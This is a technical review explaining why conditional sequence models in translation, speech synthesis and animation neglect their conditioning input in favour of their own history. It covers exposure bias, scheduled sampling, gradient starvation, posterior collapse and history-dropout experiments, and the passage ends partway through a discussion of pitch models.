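# Why conditional sequence models ignore their conditioning input and rely on their own history

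## What it means for a model to ignore its condition

A conditional sequence model produces a sequence one step at a time, guided by an outside signal. Translation systems produce words from a sentence in another language, speech synthesisers produce short slices of sound from a text, and animation systems produce body poses from a path or a joystick. The model computes each step from the outside signal, called the *condition*, and the steps that came before, called the *history*.

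The condition and the history often carry overlapping information. If a character has walked for the last second, that second of poses already predicts the next pose well, whatever the player is pressing. Models trained on such data often continue their history and respond weakly, or not at all, to the condition. This failure is *condition neglect*. Early versions of the animation system *MoGlow* (2019) kept characters walking or running when the control signal called for no movement. A related failure in robotics is the copycat policy, a controller that repeats its last action. The output may still look or sound natural, which makes the fault easy to miss.

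### Predicting one step at a time

Write $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for an output sequence of $T$ steps and $c$ for the condition. The probability of the whole sequence is then a product of next-step predictions:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, c)$$

The bar means "given", and $\prod$ means the product of the terms for steps 1 to $T$. The history, $y_{<t}$, is all the steps before step $t$, and it is empty at the first step. For a three-word translation, the formula multiplies the probability of the first word given the source sentence, the second given the source and the first word, and the third given the source and the first two words. If the condition changes as the sequence runs, as joystick input does, $c$ stands for the signal up to the current step.

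This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over sequences. It does not determine how much each term depends on $y_{<t}$ and how much on $c$. A neural network with parameters $\theta$ estimates each term as $p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, c)$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to maximize the sum of the logarithms of these estimates over a set of recorded examples.

During training the true sequence is available, so researchers usually use the true earlier steps as $y_{<t}$. They call this *teacher forcing* and usually trace it to Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. They use it partly because it is fast. When the true history is known in advance, suitable networks can compute every step of a sequence at once. Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues (2019), in *Parallel Scheduled Sampling*, trained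 a small dialogue model at 47 updates per second with teacher forcing, compared with 0.13 updates per second with a method that had to generate parts of the history token by token.

When the model is in use, it has no true sequence to take as history, so it uses its own output. It generates $y_1$, uses that as history for $y_2$, uses both as history for $y_3$, and so on. We call this *free-running generation*, after the "free-running mode" described in *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016).

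### A low training error and a character that will not stop

Suppose a game studio trains a model on recordings of people who walk and stop on command. The recordings have 20 frames per second, and a command to stop or start arrives about every ten seconds. (These numbers are invented but not unusual.) A model that ignores the command and simply extends the recent motion will correctly predict nearly all of the 200 or so frames between commands. It errs in the first frame or two after the motion changes. After that, the true history shows the person stopping or starting, because the person obeyed the command, so extending the recent motion gives the right answer again.

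In free-running generation, that trace is missing. If the player releases the joystick while the character is walking, the model predicts another frame of walking, which enters the history and leads the model to predict another. The history never contains a frame of slowing down for the model to continue, so a mistake that affected perhaps one frame in a hundred during training now keeps the character walking forever.

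In *Maximizing Mutual Information for Tacotron*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) make the same argument about speech synthesis. A network can reach a small training error by copying the previous audio frame, so a small error is weak evidence that the network has learned to use the text.

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio et al., 2015) reports a similar effect in speech recognition. The networks labelled each short frame of a recording with one of 180 speech states. The condition was the sound, and the history was the sequence of earlier labels. A network trained by teacher forcing mislabelled 15.0% of frames when it received the true earlier labels, as in training, and 46.0% when it had to rely on its own, as it would in use. A second network, which received only its own earlier labels during training, mislabelled 34.6% and 35.8% of frames in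 the same two tests.

Bengio and colleagues hypothesize that the data's structure is responsible. The same label persists for several frames, so a network with access to the true labels can predict well while making too little use of the sound. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because they did not change the sound and check whether the predicted labels changed, and the two error rates come from different sets of recordings. Still, both networks had the same sound available, and one made considerably better use of it.

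### A missing response to a changed condition

Training error is therefore a poor basis for a definition. A better definition compares the model's predictions with the real data for a single history $h$ under two conditions $c$ and $c'$, such as the same half-second of walking with the joystick pushed forward and with it released. Condition neglect means that the model's predictions $p_\theta(y_t \mid h, c)$ and $p_\theta(y_t \mid h, c')$ differ much less than the real distributions $p(y_t \mid h, c)$ and $p(y_t \mid h, c')$ do. The comparison can also cover a whole continuation instead of a single step.

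By this definition, heavy use of the history is not a fault in itself. A character in mid-leap cannot stop, whatever the player presses, so a model is right to let it land first. In this case the two real distributions are almost identical, and the model's predictions should be too. The speech labels are less clear-cut. The error was 15% with access to the true earlier labels and about 35% without it, and this gain reflects a real regularity, since most speech states can lead to only a few others. A model would still be ignoring the sound if it failed to respond at the frames where the sound marks a change of state.

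Nor does every wrong output count. A character that turns left at the command to turn right has responded to the command, only badly.

A model can also ignore its condition only partly. Liu and colleagues observe that Tacotron, a widely used text-to-speech model, usually follows its text but sometimes skips words, repeats them or stops early. They attribute these errors to the model depending too weakly on the text. An average over all sentences would hide most of these errors.

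### Exposure bias is a different fault

The everyday example also contains a second problem, which much of the literature treats together with the first. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called it *exposure bias*. A model is trained only on histories from the data, but in use it has to predict from histories it generated itself. One bad word produces a history unlike any in the training set, which makes the next prediction worse, and errors accumulate. Lamb and colleagues looked for this mismatch inside a network that generated vocal sounds. After 500 steps, the network's internal states during free-running generation were in a visibly different region from its states under teacher forcing.

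Exposure bias and neglect of the condition can each occur without the other. A model that generates text with no prompt has no condition to neglect, but it can still drift into nonsense through exposure bias. Even with a flawless recorded history, and so no mismatch of histories, the walking model still generates a walking frame after the command switches from "walk" to "stop". Liu and colleagues hold that teacher forcing strengthens the preference for the history, but that the preference exists without it.

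Exposure bias seems to do more damage in some media than in others. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports a considerable drop on all its quality measures when the model uses its own history instead of the true one, but cites evidence that the effect on text may be small. In *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation* (Korakakis and Vlachos, 2021), a teacher-forced German–English model scored 35.96 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, when it received the reference's earlier words, and 34.08 when it used its own. This gap probably overstates the damage, because the reference's earlier words also reveal which of several valid phrasings the reference follows.

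The two faults make each other worse. Once a self-generated history has gone wrong, the condition is the only input that is still correct, and a model that neglects it has no other way to recover. This may be why some authors use one name for both faults. *Controllable Neural Prosody Synthesis* (Morrison, Jin and colleagues, 2020), which describes a system that generates the pitch contour of a spoken sentence, uses "exposure bias" for a network that ignores its current input features in favour of its internal state. *Investigation of learning abilities on linguistic features in sequence-to-sequence text-to-speech synthesis* (2020) applies the term to a decoder that ignores the encoded text, and mentions the accumulation of errors in the next sentence. A claim that a method "reduces exposure bias" can therefore refer to either fault, and readers can tell which only from the experiment behind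 it.

### Scheduled sampling, and why it may leave the condition unread

Bengio and colleagues designed *scheduled sampling* as a remedy for exposure bias. At each step of a training sequence, the network receives the true previous token with probability $\varepsilon$ and a token it has just generated with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The target is always the true next token. Training begins with $\varepsilon$ near 1, because an untrained network would produce only noise, and lowers $\varepsilon$ gradually. In image captioning, the method raised the BLEU-4 score from 28.8 to 30.6, while a network that received only its own words from the start scored 11.2. The team's entry won the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge.

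The procedure makes the history less reliable and leaves the condition unchanged. Whether the model then uses the condition more depends on how unreliable the history becomes. In slow-moving signals, the history may stay almost as reliable as before. For example, when a model generates a walking character's pose a twentieth of a second ahead, the result is almost the real pose. If generated poses replace only a few real ones, the model can still get a low error by extending the recent motion. In a long unbroken stretch of generated history, however, the character can keep walking while the target stands still, and only the command explains the difference.

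The speech-recognition results fit this account. When Bengio and colleagues lowered the share of true labels from 90% to 50% and kept it there, the error in use fell only from 46.0% to 42.0%. Two schedules that ended with no true labels reduced it to 34.5% and 35.0%.

Training on generated histories has a cost, however. Ranzato and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the fifth word of the true sentence is still the target, and training pushes the model to produce "walk" a second time. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, turned this worry into a proof for sequences of two symbols. When the first symbol is the true one, the best prediction for the second is $P(y_2 \mid y_1)$. When the first symbol is a generated one, it has no connection with the true second symbol, and the best prediction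 is the overall frequency $P(y_2)$. Scheduled sampling mixes the two cases. If the model already has the right distribution for the first symbol, the training objective is lowest at

$$\varepsilon \, P(y_2 \mid y_1) + (1-\varepsilon) \, P(y_2)$$

which is the true answer only when $\varepsilon = 1$ or when the symbols are independent. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the history drops out. Huszár concluded that the method pushes a network towards counting its position in the sequence and paying no attention to what came before.

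His derivation contains no condition. With one added, the expression becomes $\varepsilon \, P(y_2 \mid y_1, c) + (1-\varepsilon) \, P(y_2 \mid c)$, which at small $\varepsilon$ depends very little on the history $y_1$ but still depends on the condition $c$. So scheduled sampling can make a model rely more on its condition, but as a by-product of training it to rely less on its history, even where the history is right.

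Korakakis and Vlachos studied translation models using layerwise relevance propagation, which divides the credit for each predicted word among the input words. In teacher-forced models, the source sentence's share of the credit shrank as the translation grew longer. Scheduled sampling slowed that decline. But when the German–English model trained with scheduled sampling was given correct earlier words, its score fell from 34.65 to 29.84, whereas the teacher-forced model's score rose. The credit shares are indirect evidence about condition neglect, because they don't directly measure how predictions respond to a changed source sentence.

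Several remedies for condition neglect draw on ordinary dropout. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) describes a form of dropout that switches off a random half of a network's internal units on each training case, so that no unit comes to depend on particular others. This is meant to reduce overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples closely but fails on new ones, and does not specifically target the history.

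## Theoretical arguments for why the history wins

How much a model loses by ignoring its conditioning input depends on how well the history alone predicts the next step. For a perfect learner, information theory gives the exact amount, which is small in slowly changing data but rarely zero. A full explanation must therefore also cover why real training fails to gain the small improvement that using the input would bring.

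### The information gain of the condition

Maximum-likelihood training charges a model $-\log_2 q$ bits for a step to which the model gave probability $q$. A step predicted at 50% costs 1 bit, and a step predicted at 98% costs 0.03 bits. Suppose a model receives only the history and predicts with some distribution $q$, while the real distribution is $p$. Its average loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(Y_t \mid Y_{<t})\right] = \mathrm{H}(Y_t \mid Y_{<t}) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)\right]$$

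The first part is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the next step that remains once the history is known. It depends only on the data. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the real one. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two agree, so the lowest possible loss is $\mathrm{H}(Y_t \mid Y_{<t})$. By the same reasoning, a model that also receives the condition $C$ can get down to $\mathrm{H}(Y_t \mid Y_{<t}, C)$. The difference is

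$$\mathrm{H}(Y_t \mid Y_{<t}) - \mathrm{H}(Y_t \mid Y_{<t}, C) = I(Y_t; C \mid Y_{<t})$$

This is the *information gain of the condition*, which textbooks call conditional mutual information. It is zero exactly when, for every pair of history and condition in the data, knowing the condition as well as the history does not change the probabilities for the next step. A condition that is highly informative by itself can therefore have a gain near zero if the history already supplies the same information.

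The result does not depend much on the choice of a logarithmic loss. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) requires only that the measured benefit of an extra input not grow when someone re-describes the outcome without adding information. If the outcome has three or more possible values, conditional mutual information is the only measure that meets this requirement, up to a constant factor, though other measures also meet it when there are only two values.

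When the condition changes as the sequence runs, the gain summed over all steps is called directed information. *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (2009) shows that this sum measures how much such a side signal helps in compressing a sequence step by step.

### A command that rarely changes

Take a character whose every frame is either "moving" or "still". A go/stop command stays the same from one frame to the next with probability 0.98, so it changes about once in 50 frames, and the character obeys at once. The last frame then predicts the next one with 98% accuracy. A model that reads the command makes no errors at all, so the gain is the whole of the remaining uncertainty:

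$$-0.98 \log_2 0.98 - 0.02 \log_2 0.02 \approx 0.141 \text{ bits per frame}$$

In free-running generation, the copying model keeps repeating its first frame while the command changes. If the first frame was right, the chance of a match after $n$ more frames is $(1 + 0.96^n)/2$. At 20 frames per second, that is 72% after one second and 51% after five. Sampling does not help, because a model that switches at random in 2% of frames does so at moments unrelated to the command, and its chance of a match also falls to 50%. A model that always follows the command therefore has a training loss just 0.141 bits per frame lower than one that eventually matches it only by chance.

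The gain rises if the history becomes a worse predictor. At half the frame rate, the command is the same in consecutive frames with probability $0.98^2 + 0.02^2 = 0.961$, and the gain is 0.239 bits. The gain per second falls a little, though, because there are half as many frames. Random deletion has a larger effect. Suppose the model receives one past frame and can tell when that frame is missing. Without it, the next frame is equally likely to take either value, and the command provides a full bit. Deleting the frame with probability $d$ therefore gives an average gain of $0.141(1-d) + d$.

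| History that the model receives | Gain of the command, bits per frame |
|---|---|
| Last frame | 0.141 |
| Last frame, at half the frame rate | 0.239 |
| Last frame, deleted 50% of the time | 0.571 |
| Last frame, deleted 95% of the time | 0.957 |
| All past frames, each deleted 50% of the time | 0.225 |
| All past frames, each deleted 95% of the time | 0.692 |

*MoGlow* gives the same explanation for using lower frame rates and frame deletion. Both make recent poses less informative, which makes the control signal relatively more valuable. But the last two rows of the table show that deleting the last frame achieves much less when a model can look further back, because the frame before it is still a good predictor. A model with a long memory needs far heavier deletion for the same effect.

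The 0.141 bits are also spread very unevenly across frames. A model that assigns a change of state its true probability of 2% has a loss of 5.64 bits on each frame where the state changes and 0.03 bits on every other frame. About four fifths of the reduction in loss from reading the command therefore comes from the 2% of frames with a change.

All these figures assume a learner that can extract any information its inputs contain. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) drops that assumption and measures what a restricted family of predictors can gain from an input. Suppose the command arrives through two switches, and "go" means that exactly one is on. Each switch is on half the time whatever the command is, so neither is informative alone. An unrestricted learner still gains 0.141 bits from the pair, but a predictor that only adds up weighted inputs gains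 nothing. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures this kind of gain by training one small predictor on a baseline input and another on the baseline plus an extra input, then comparing their performance.

The distinction matters because real conditions vary in how much processing they need. A joystick position nearly gives the answer directly, but text is more like the two switches, because a speech model must first determine which letter it has reached and how that letter sounds in context.

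### When the condition adds nothing

The simplest explanation for why a model ignores its conditioning input is that the input adds no information beyond the history. Suppose that each recording contains only walking or only standing, with a constant command. The command provides one bit of information at the first frame and none afterwards. A perfect learner would read the command once and could then continue the motion from its own previous frames.

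If a user switches the command to "stop" halfway through a walk, the training data do not determine what such a model does, because no recording pairs a walking history with a stop command. A network that would stop and one that would keep walking have the same training loss, and more recordings of the same kind would not change that. Condition neglect is also harder to define here. There is no recorded behaviour to compare the model with, so one has to ask what a person would have done if someone had changed the command.

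The same can happen in models that predict the result of an action. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the recorded expert always takes the same action in a given situation, a model can predict what comes next without using the action.

Redundancy fully explains the failure only in the extreme case where the history supplies everything the command does. In the go/stop example, the history supplies 0.859 of the one bit that the command carries about the output, and a perfect learner would use the command to gain the other 0.141 bits. This gain may be hard to notice in practice, since a real pose has many more sources of uncertainty than one go/stop bit. The human skeleton in *MoGlow* has 63 numbers per frame, and the loss covers all of them. But if the command changes even occasionally in the data, the gain is small but not zero, and redundancy can't explain why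 training misses it.

### When the network learns the condition late or weakly

A network learns through small corrections, and with the usual classification loss, each correction is proportional to the probability the network still gives to the wrong answer. Once the network gets most answers right using one input, the corrections are too small for it to learn much about another, which is called *gradient starvation*. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analyses a network trained on examples that all contain one useful feature and only sometimes contain a second. The frequent feature slows the learning of the rare one.

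Suppose a model of the go/stop character has one weight for the last frame and one for the command. Before training, it gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.5 on every frame. After it has learned to copy the last frame with 98% confidence, that probability averages 0.039, so the gradient that increases the command's weight is about 13 times smaller.

The force on the command's weight is still not zero, and by then the weight for the last frame has stopped changing, so this model would learn the command with enough further training. It would never reach this state from an ordinary start, because the initial force on the command's weight (0.50) is slightly greater than that on the history's (0.48), and the two weights grow together. So starvation can explain neglect only if the condition is slower to learn than the history, either because its signal is weak or because the network has to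 work to decode it.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, prove a stronger result, which concerns the end of training as well as its speed. They give each feature a strength $s$, which reflects how strongly the untrained network's internal representation expresses it, and write $z^*$ for the trained network's response to the feature. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}s_1^2} < 0$$

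Making feature 1 stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to feature 2 when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the training examples mix them slightly. The proof of this covers two classes, two features and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters, trained with a small penalty on large weights.

The simplest experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues used points in a plane. When a straight line could not separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes by a thin margin, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this. Pezeshki and colleagues propose penalising large outputs instead of large weights, which in their analysis stops the features from interfering with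 one another.

They also note that starvation can be useful. If the dominant feature is as reliable in use as in training, ignoring weaker features may prevent overfitting. A sequence model doesn't meet this condition, because its history becomes less reliable in free-running generation.

A weakly learned command would also look different from an ignored one, because a player would find the controls sluggish rather than broken. Suppose the small go/stop model has its full copying weight of 3.9 and its command weight has reached 1.0, both in log-odds. It has then gained about a third of the available 0.141 bits. When the player presses "stop", the character has a 5% chance of stopping in each frame, so it walks on for 19 frames on average, or almost a second.

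### Simple features that crowd out better ones

Gradient starvation in its pure form assumes a dominant feature that leaves almost no errors, but copying the last frame has an error rate of 2%. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives reasons to doubt that these errors are enough to teach the network about the command.

They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary of a classifier using only that feature would need. For one type of network and data, they prove that early training puts nearly all the weight on a feature that needs only one piece, and hardly changes the weights of an equally predictive feature that needs more. This tendency is called *simplicity bias*. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a more general definition for networks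 with one hidden layer.

The experiment closest to the go/stop example had one simple feature that was right 95% of the time and many complex features that were each always right. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% test accuracy, so they could learn them. When the simple feature was added, test accuracy fell to about 95%. Scrambling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while the complex features had no influence on the networks' answers. A search over learning rates and other training settings did not fix the problem.

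The same networks got between 98.4% and 99.9% of their training examples right, more than they could have using the simple feature alone. Since they were not using the complex features, they had presumably memorised the exceptions. A sequence model could likewise memorise the frames at which a command changes, especially if its training set is small.

These were classifiers on artificial data, not sequence models. Each complex feature needed seven alternating regions, whereas a go/stop command is about as simple as an input can be, so simplicity bias predicts little neglect of that command. It fits text-to-speech much better, because copying the last slice of sound is trivial and using the text is not. Animation is somewhere in between. The control signal in *MoGlow* is only three numbers per frame, but turning a change of speed into a believable change of pose is much harder than repeating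 the last pose.

### Recent theory on shortcuts in sequence models

Much of the recent theory for sequences starts from the path-star task of Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024). A language model receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, which has several arms leading out from a centre. It also receives the name of the node at the end of one arm, and must write out that arm from the centre to the named target. The first node after the centre is hard to find because the model has to trace the arm back from the target. Under teacher forcing, the model can find each later node with a single lookup of which node follows the previous one.

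With five arms of ten nodes each, a model that guesses the first node and looks up the rest gets 92% of the nodes right under teacher forcing, but it generates the correct arm only 20% of the time on its own. The pattern matches the go/stop example, except that the benefit of using the target's name is much more concentrated, since the name provides 2.3 bits of information at the first node and none after that.

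*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes how training fails in two stages. The model first learns the lookup, which predicts all the later nodes. It then has to learn the first node without help from the errors on those later nodes, and it fails. It memorises the answers for the training graphs and picks an arm at random for new ones. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) similarly attributes the failure to the lookup, which absorbs the supervision from every token but one.

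Exposure bias does not cause the wrong first node, because the model has generated nothing yet and its history contains no errors. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) treats exposure bias as a further problem, in which the error at the unlearned node leads to more errors.

The lookup shortcut is probably not the only obstacle. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) tests a related task on tree-shaped graphs where the shortcut is not available. Models trained on ordinary next-token prediction then begin to learn to plan, which supports the account above, but training them to predict several future tokens at once still works better.

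*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) explains why a partial solution can last so long. It studies sequences in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. A transformer (the standard language-model design) that uses too few of those earlier tokens can be at a point where the loss is almost flat in every direction, so training changes it very slowly. The theorem is about neglected parts of the history, not a neglected condition, and it holds in the limit of long sequences and large weights. Still, it shows how a model could ignore a useful input for a long time and then start using it.

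*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports that examples a model can solve by a shortcut often produce strong gradients that dominate training. This can be reconciled with gradient starvation, in which solved examples produce weak gradients, if the gradients are strong while the model is learning the shortcut and fade afterwards. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models training as a competition between shortcut features and the features that matter. It finds that randomness in the data can keep the shortcut dominant, though its illustration uses coloured images of digits.

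### Why the argument about latent codes does not carry over

In all these accounts, a perfect learner would use any condition with positive information gain. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (Chen, Kingma and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which even a perfect learner should ignore an input. Papers on condition neglect often cite this argument, but it concerns a special kind of input.

A variational autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns an example $x$ into a *latent code* $z$, a set of numbers drawn from a distribution $q(z \mid x)$. The decoder reconstructs the example from the code. To generate something new, one draws a code from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, the prior, and decodes it. Training minimises

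$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[-\log p(x \mid z)\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes codes that differ from the prior, and it rises as the code carries more information about the example. In *posterior collapse*, the encoder produces the same distribution of codes for every example. The penalty drops to zero, the code contains no information about the example, and the decoder ignores it. This often happens when the decoder also receives its own earlier outputs.

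Researchers had usually blamed the early phase of training, when codes are nearly useless and avoiding the penalty is the easiest improvement. Chen and colleagues argue that better training would not help. They treat the loss as the length of a message that transmits the data, and show that its average is at least

$$\mathrm{H}(\text{data}) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\right)\right]$$

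The second term is the extra description length due to an imperfect encoder, one whose codes do not match the codes that could have produced $x$. Practical encoders are always imperfect. A powerful enough decoder can reach $\mathrm{H}(\text{data})$ from its history alone, so using the code can only add to the description length. The decoder therefore models whatever it can from the history, and only the remainder goes into the code.

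Suppose the go/stop character's command is hidden and the encoder has to invent a code for it. A code that records every change reduces the reconstruction loss by 0.141 bits per frame but adds at least as much in penalty. It breaks even at best, and any flaw in the encoder makes the total loss higher than it would be without the code, so a perfect learner ignores it. If the real command is supplied instead, the learner uses it, because it gives the same 0.141-bit reduction and the penalty term doesn't apply to inputs supplied from outside the model.

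Lucas and Verbeek (2017) confirm the point for latent-code models in *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders*. They add a second decoder that has no history and must reconstruct the image from the code alone, which forces the code to carry information. Once the model has incurred the penalty for encoding that information, the main decoder, however powerful, does best to use it, because conditioning on the code never increases entropy: $\mathrm{H}(X \mid Z) \le \mathrm{H}(X)$. A supplied condition carries information without this penalty, so the decoder does best to use it too.

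Liu and colleagues extend the argument of Chen and colleagues to speech by treating the alignment between text and sound as a latent code, although Tacotron computes that alignment deterministically and without a penalty. The argument applies fully to a system that compresses its condition into a penalised code, but it is less useful as a general explanation of why models ignore text or joystick input.

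The older explanation, about early training, carries over better. A new text encoder also produces noise at first, and it gets little training signal to improve if the decoder can predict well enough from the history. This requires no penalty. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) discusses a task in which a model writes two sibling nodes of a graph and then their parent. The efficient method is to choose the parent first and let it determine both siblings. But a model trained to predict the next token learns to guess the second sibling from the first, which leaves no training signal for learning to plan the parent in advance.

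An experiment in which history dropout helps is consistent with either explanation, so it cannot settle which is right. Chen and colleagues note that weakening the decoder with dropout encourages the use of latent codes, and their theory explains why. But in the go/stop example, which has no latent code, the same deletion of history raises the value of a supplied command from 0.141 to 0.571 bits.

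Chen and colleagues' own remedy lets the decoder use only a small window of neighbouring pixels, so the overall structure of the image has to pass through the code. This would not help with the go/stop character, because the most recent frame already contains everything in the past that helps predict the next one. Even a one-frame window leaves the gain at exactly 0.141 bits. A remedy for a slowly changing command would have to remove the nearest frames instead.

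## Training experiments in text, speech and motion

If a model ignores its condition because its history predicts the next step too well, training it with a less informative history should make it follow the condition more closely. Researchers have tried this on sentences, pitch contours, synthetic speech and animated characters, usually by deleting parts of the history at random.

Training on damaged histories also makes a model handle its own mistakes better, so an improvement in free-running generation may come from reduced exposure bias rather than from greater use of the condition. Several of the experiments also measured how good the output sounded or looked, which depends only partly on whether it followed the condition.

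### How history dropout works

*History dropout* deletes whole past steps at random during training. Depending on the field, papers call it word dropout, frame dropout or data dropout. Each past step $y_i$ disappears with probability $d$, and a placeholder $\varnothing$ takes its place:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \begin{cases} \varnothing & \text{with probability } d \\ y_i & \text{with probability } 1-d \end{cases}$$

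Training then minimises $-\log p_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{y}_{<t}, c)$. The target $y_t$ and the condition $c$ stay intact, so when the most recent steps are missing, the model has to rely on the condition and any older steps that remain. Setting $d=0$ gives ordinary teacher forcing, and $d=1$ removes all of the history. Related methods add noise to past video frames or drop past motion from the input of a driving policy.

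Unlike scheduled sampling, history dropout never puts a wrong step into the history, so it avoids Huszár's objection. If the model can detect which steps are missing, its best prediction is the true distribution given the remaining steps and the condition. With a complete history, this is $p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, c)$, the same target as in teacher forcing. A perfect learner given the full history at inference would therefore gain nothing from history dropout, at least for combinations of history and condition that occur in the data. If a real network follows its condition better after such training, the dropout has probably corrected a learning failure, such as gradient starvation or simplicity bias.

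The choice of placeholder affects whether the model can distinguish a gap from real data. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) replaced deleted words with a generic "unknown word" token. *An RNN-based Quantized F0 Model with Multi-tier Feedback Links* (Wang, Takaki and Yamagishi, 2017) represented each pitch value as a list of 128 numbers, one of which was 1 and the rest 0, and replaced past values with lists of only zeros. Such a list never occurs in the data, so the network can recognise it as a gap. Zero would be more ambiguous for a measurement scaled to have an average of zero, because it would also be an ordinary value.

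Researchers also disagree on whether to keep deleting history after training. Bowman and colleagues then gave their model all its earlier words, except in the version trained with none, and *MoGlow* also turned dropout off. Wang (2018), in *Fundamental Frequency Modeling for Neural-Network-Based Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis*, kept it on. So did Lorenzo-Trueba, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Can we steal your vocal identity from the Internet?*, who deleted 25% of the fed-back sound frames in a system that imitated Barack Obama's voice. With dropout on, the model sees the same kind of gaps as in training. Turning it off gives the model more information, but possibly in a form it has rarely or never seen.

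### Word dropout in text autoencoders

Bowman and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder whose decoder rebuilt each sentence word by word from a latent code and the earlier words. In nearly all ordinary training runs, the code ended up carrying no information, and the decoder behaved like a plain language model. They used word dropout to counter this problem, which is called posterior collapse.

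"Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space" attributes the problem to early training, when the decoder learns the easy patterns among neighbouring words and comes to ignore the code. To counter this, the researchers used word dropout and a penalty on informative codes that started at zero and rose gradually.

Their first experiment used the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The losses below are per sentence, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and the autoencoder's loss includes the penalty for its code.

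| Decoder's history | Loss without a code | Loss with a code | Part due to the code's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier words available | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| All earlier words deleted | 135 | 125 | 15 |

The penalty is an upper limit on the average information in the code. Removing the decoder's history raised that limit from about 3 bits per sentence to about 22. The code then reduced the total loss by 10 nats, whereas it had added 1 when the decoder had its history. The loss was still 125, far above the 101 reached with the history, so the code did not come close to replacing the missing words.

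In a second experiment, on sentences from books, Bowman and colleagues varied the share of words they deleted. Deleting more words made the code carry more information but worsened the overall fit. With no deletion, random codes produced stock phrases such as "he said". The sentences became more varied with a quarter of the words deleted, but began to repeat themselves with half deleted. With all the words deleted, they contained strings such as "of of of".

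Applying ordinary dropout to the numbers that represent each word did not make the model use the code. A plausible reason is that the remaining numbers still identify the word, so the decoder loses little information about the preceding words.

These results show that a strong history can make a model neglect another input. They are weaker evidence about a supplied condition such as text or a joystick signal, because the model is not penalized for using it.

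Changing the decoder may also help. *Generating Sentences Using a Dynamic Canvas* (2018) used 30% word dropout for its baseline, but trained its own model both with and without dropout to show that its design did not need it. Both models still had a penalty that rose gradually from zero, so the experiment did not test training without countermeasures.

### Pitch models that stress the wrong syllable

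The pitch model by Wang and colleagues is a closer test because it has a real conditioning input. It generates the pitch of the voice from a description of the text, such as the sounds and syllables. At each step it also receives the pitch of the previous frame, which is usually close to the pitch it has to predict.

Without dropout, the model produced smooth contours but tended to ignore the text, for example by putting pitch accents on unstressed syllables. This is condition neglect in its plainest form, a natural-sounding melody that belongs to some other sentence. Wang and colleagues then varied the share of past pitch values they set to zero:

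| Past values set to zero | Correlation with the recorded pitch | Unnatural jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.634 | 1.22% |
| 25% | 0.695 | 1.18% |
| 50% | 0.727 | 1.18% |
| 75% | 0.739 | 1.41% |
| No feedback at all | 0.760 | 5.68% |

An unnatural jump is a change between neighbouring frames more than three standard deviations from the average change in real speech.

The model without feedback had the best correlation, but it also had almost five times as many jumps, and listeners preferred a model with feedback and 50% dropout in about two thirds of comparisons. Wang and colleagues chose 50% after informal listening, as a compromise between smoothness and attention to the text.

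It is unclear how much of the gain in correlation came from better use of the text. When the model with feedback received the recorded pitch as its history, its output was almost identical to the recording. Most of its error therefore accumulated as it was fed its own earlier outputs, which suggests exposure bias. The misplaced accents are better evidence that the model ignored the text, but Wang and colleagues do not report how often these accents occurred with and without dropout.

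Wang repeated the comparison on Japanese speech and also measured how well each model predicted the next step from the true history. The model without dropout had the highest likelihood on this test but the lowest correlation in free-running generation. Its correlation was 0.881, compared with 0.909 for the model with 75% dropout and 0.907 for a model with no feedback. Wang attributes this reversal to exposure bias.

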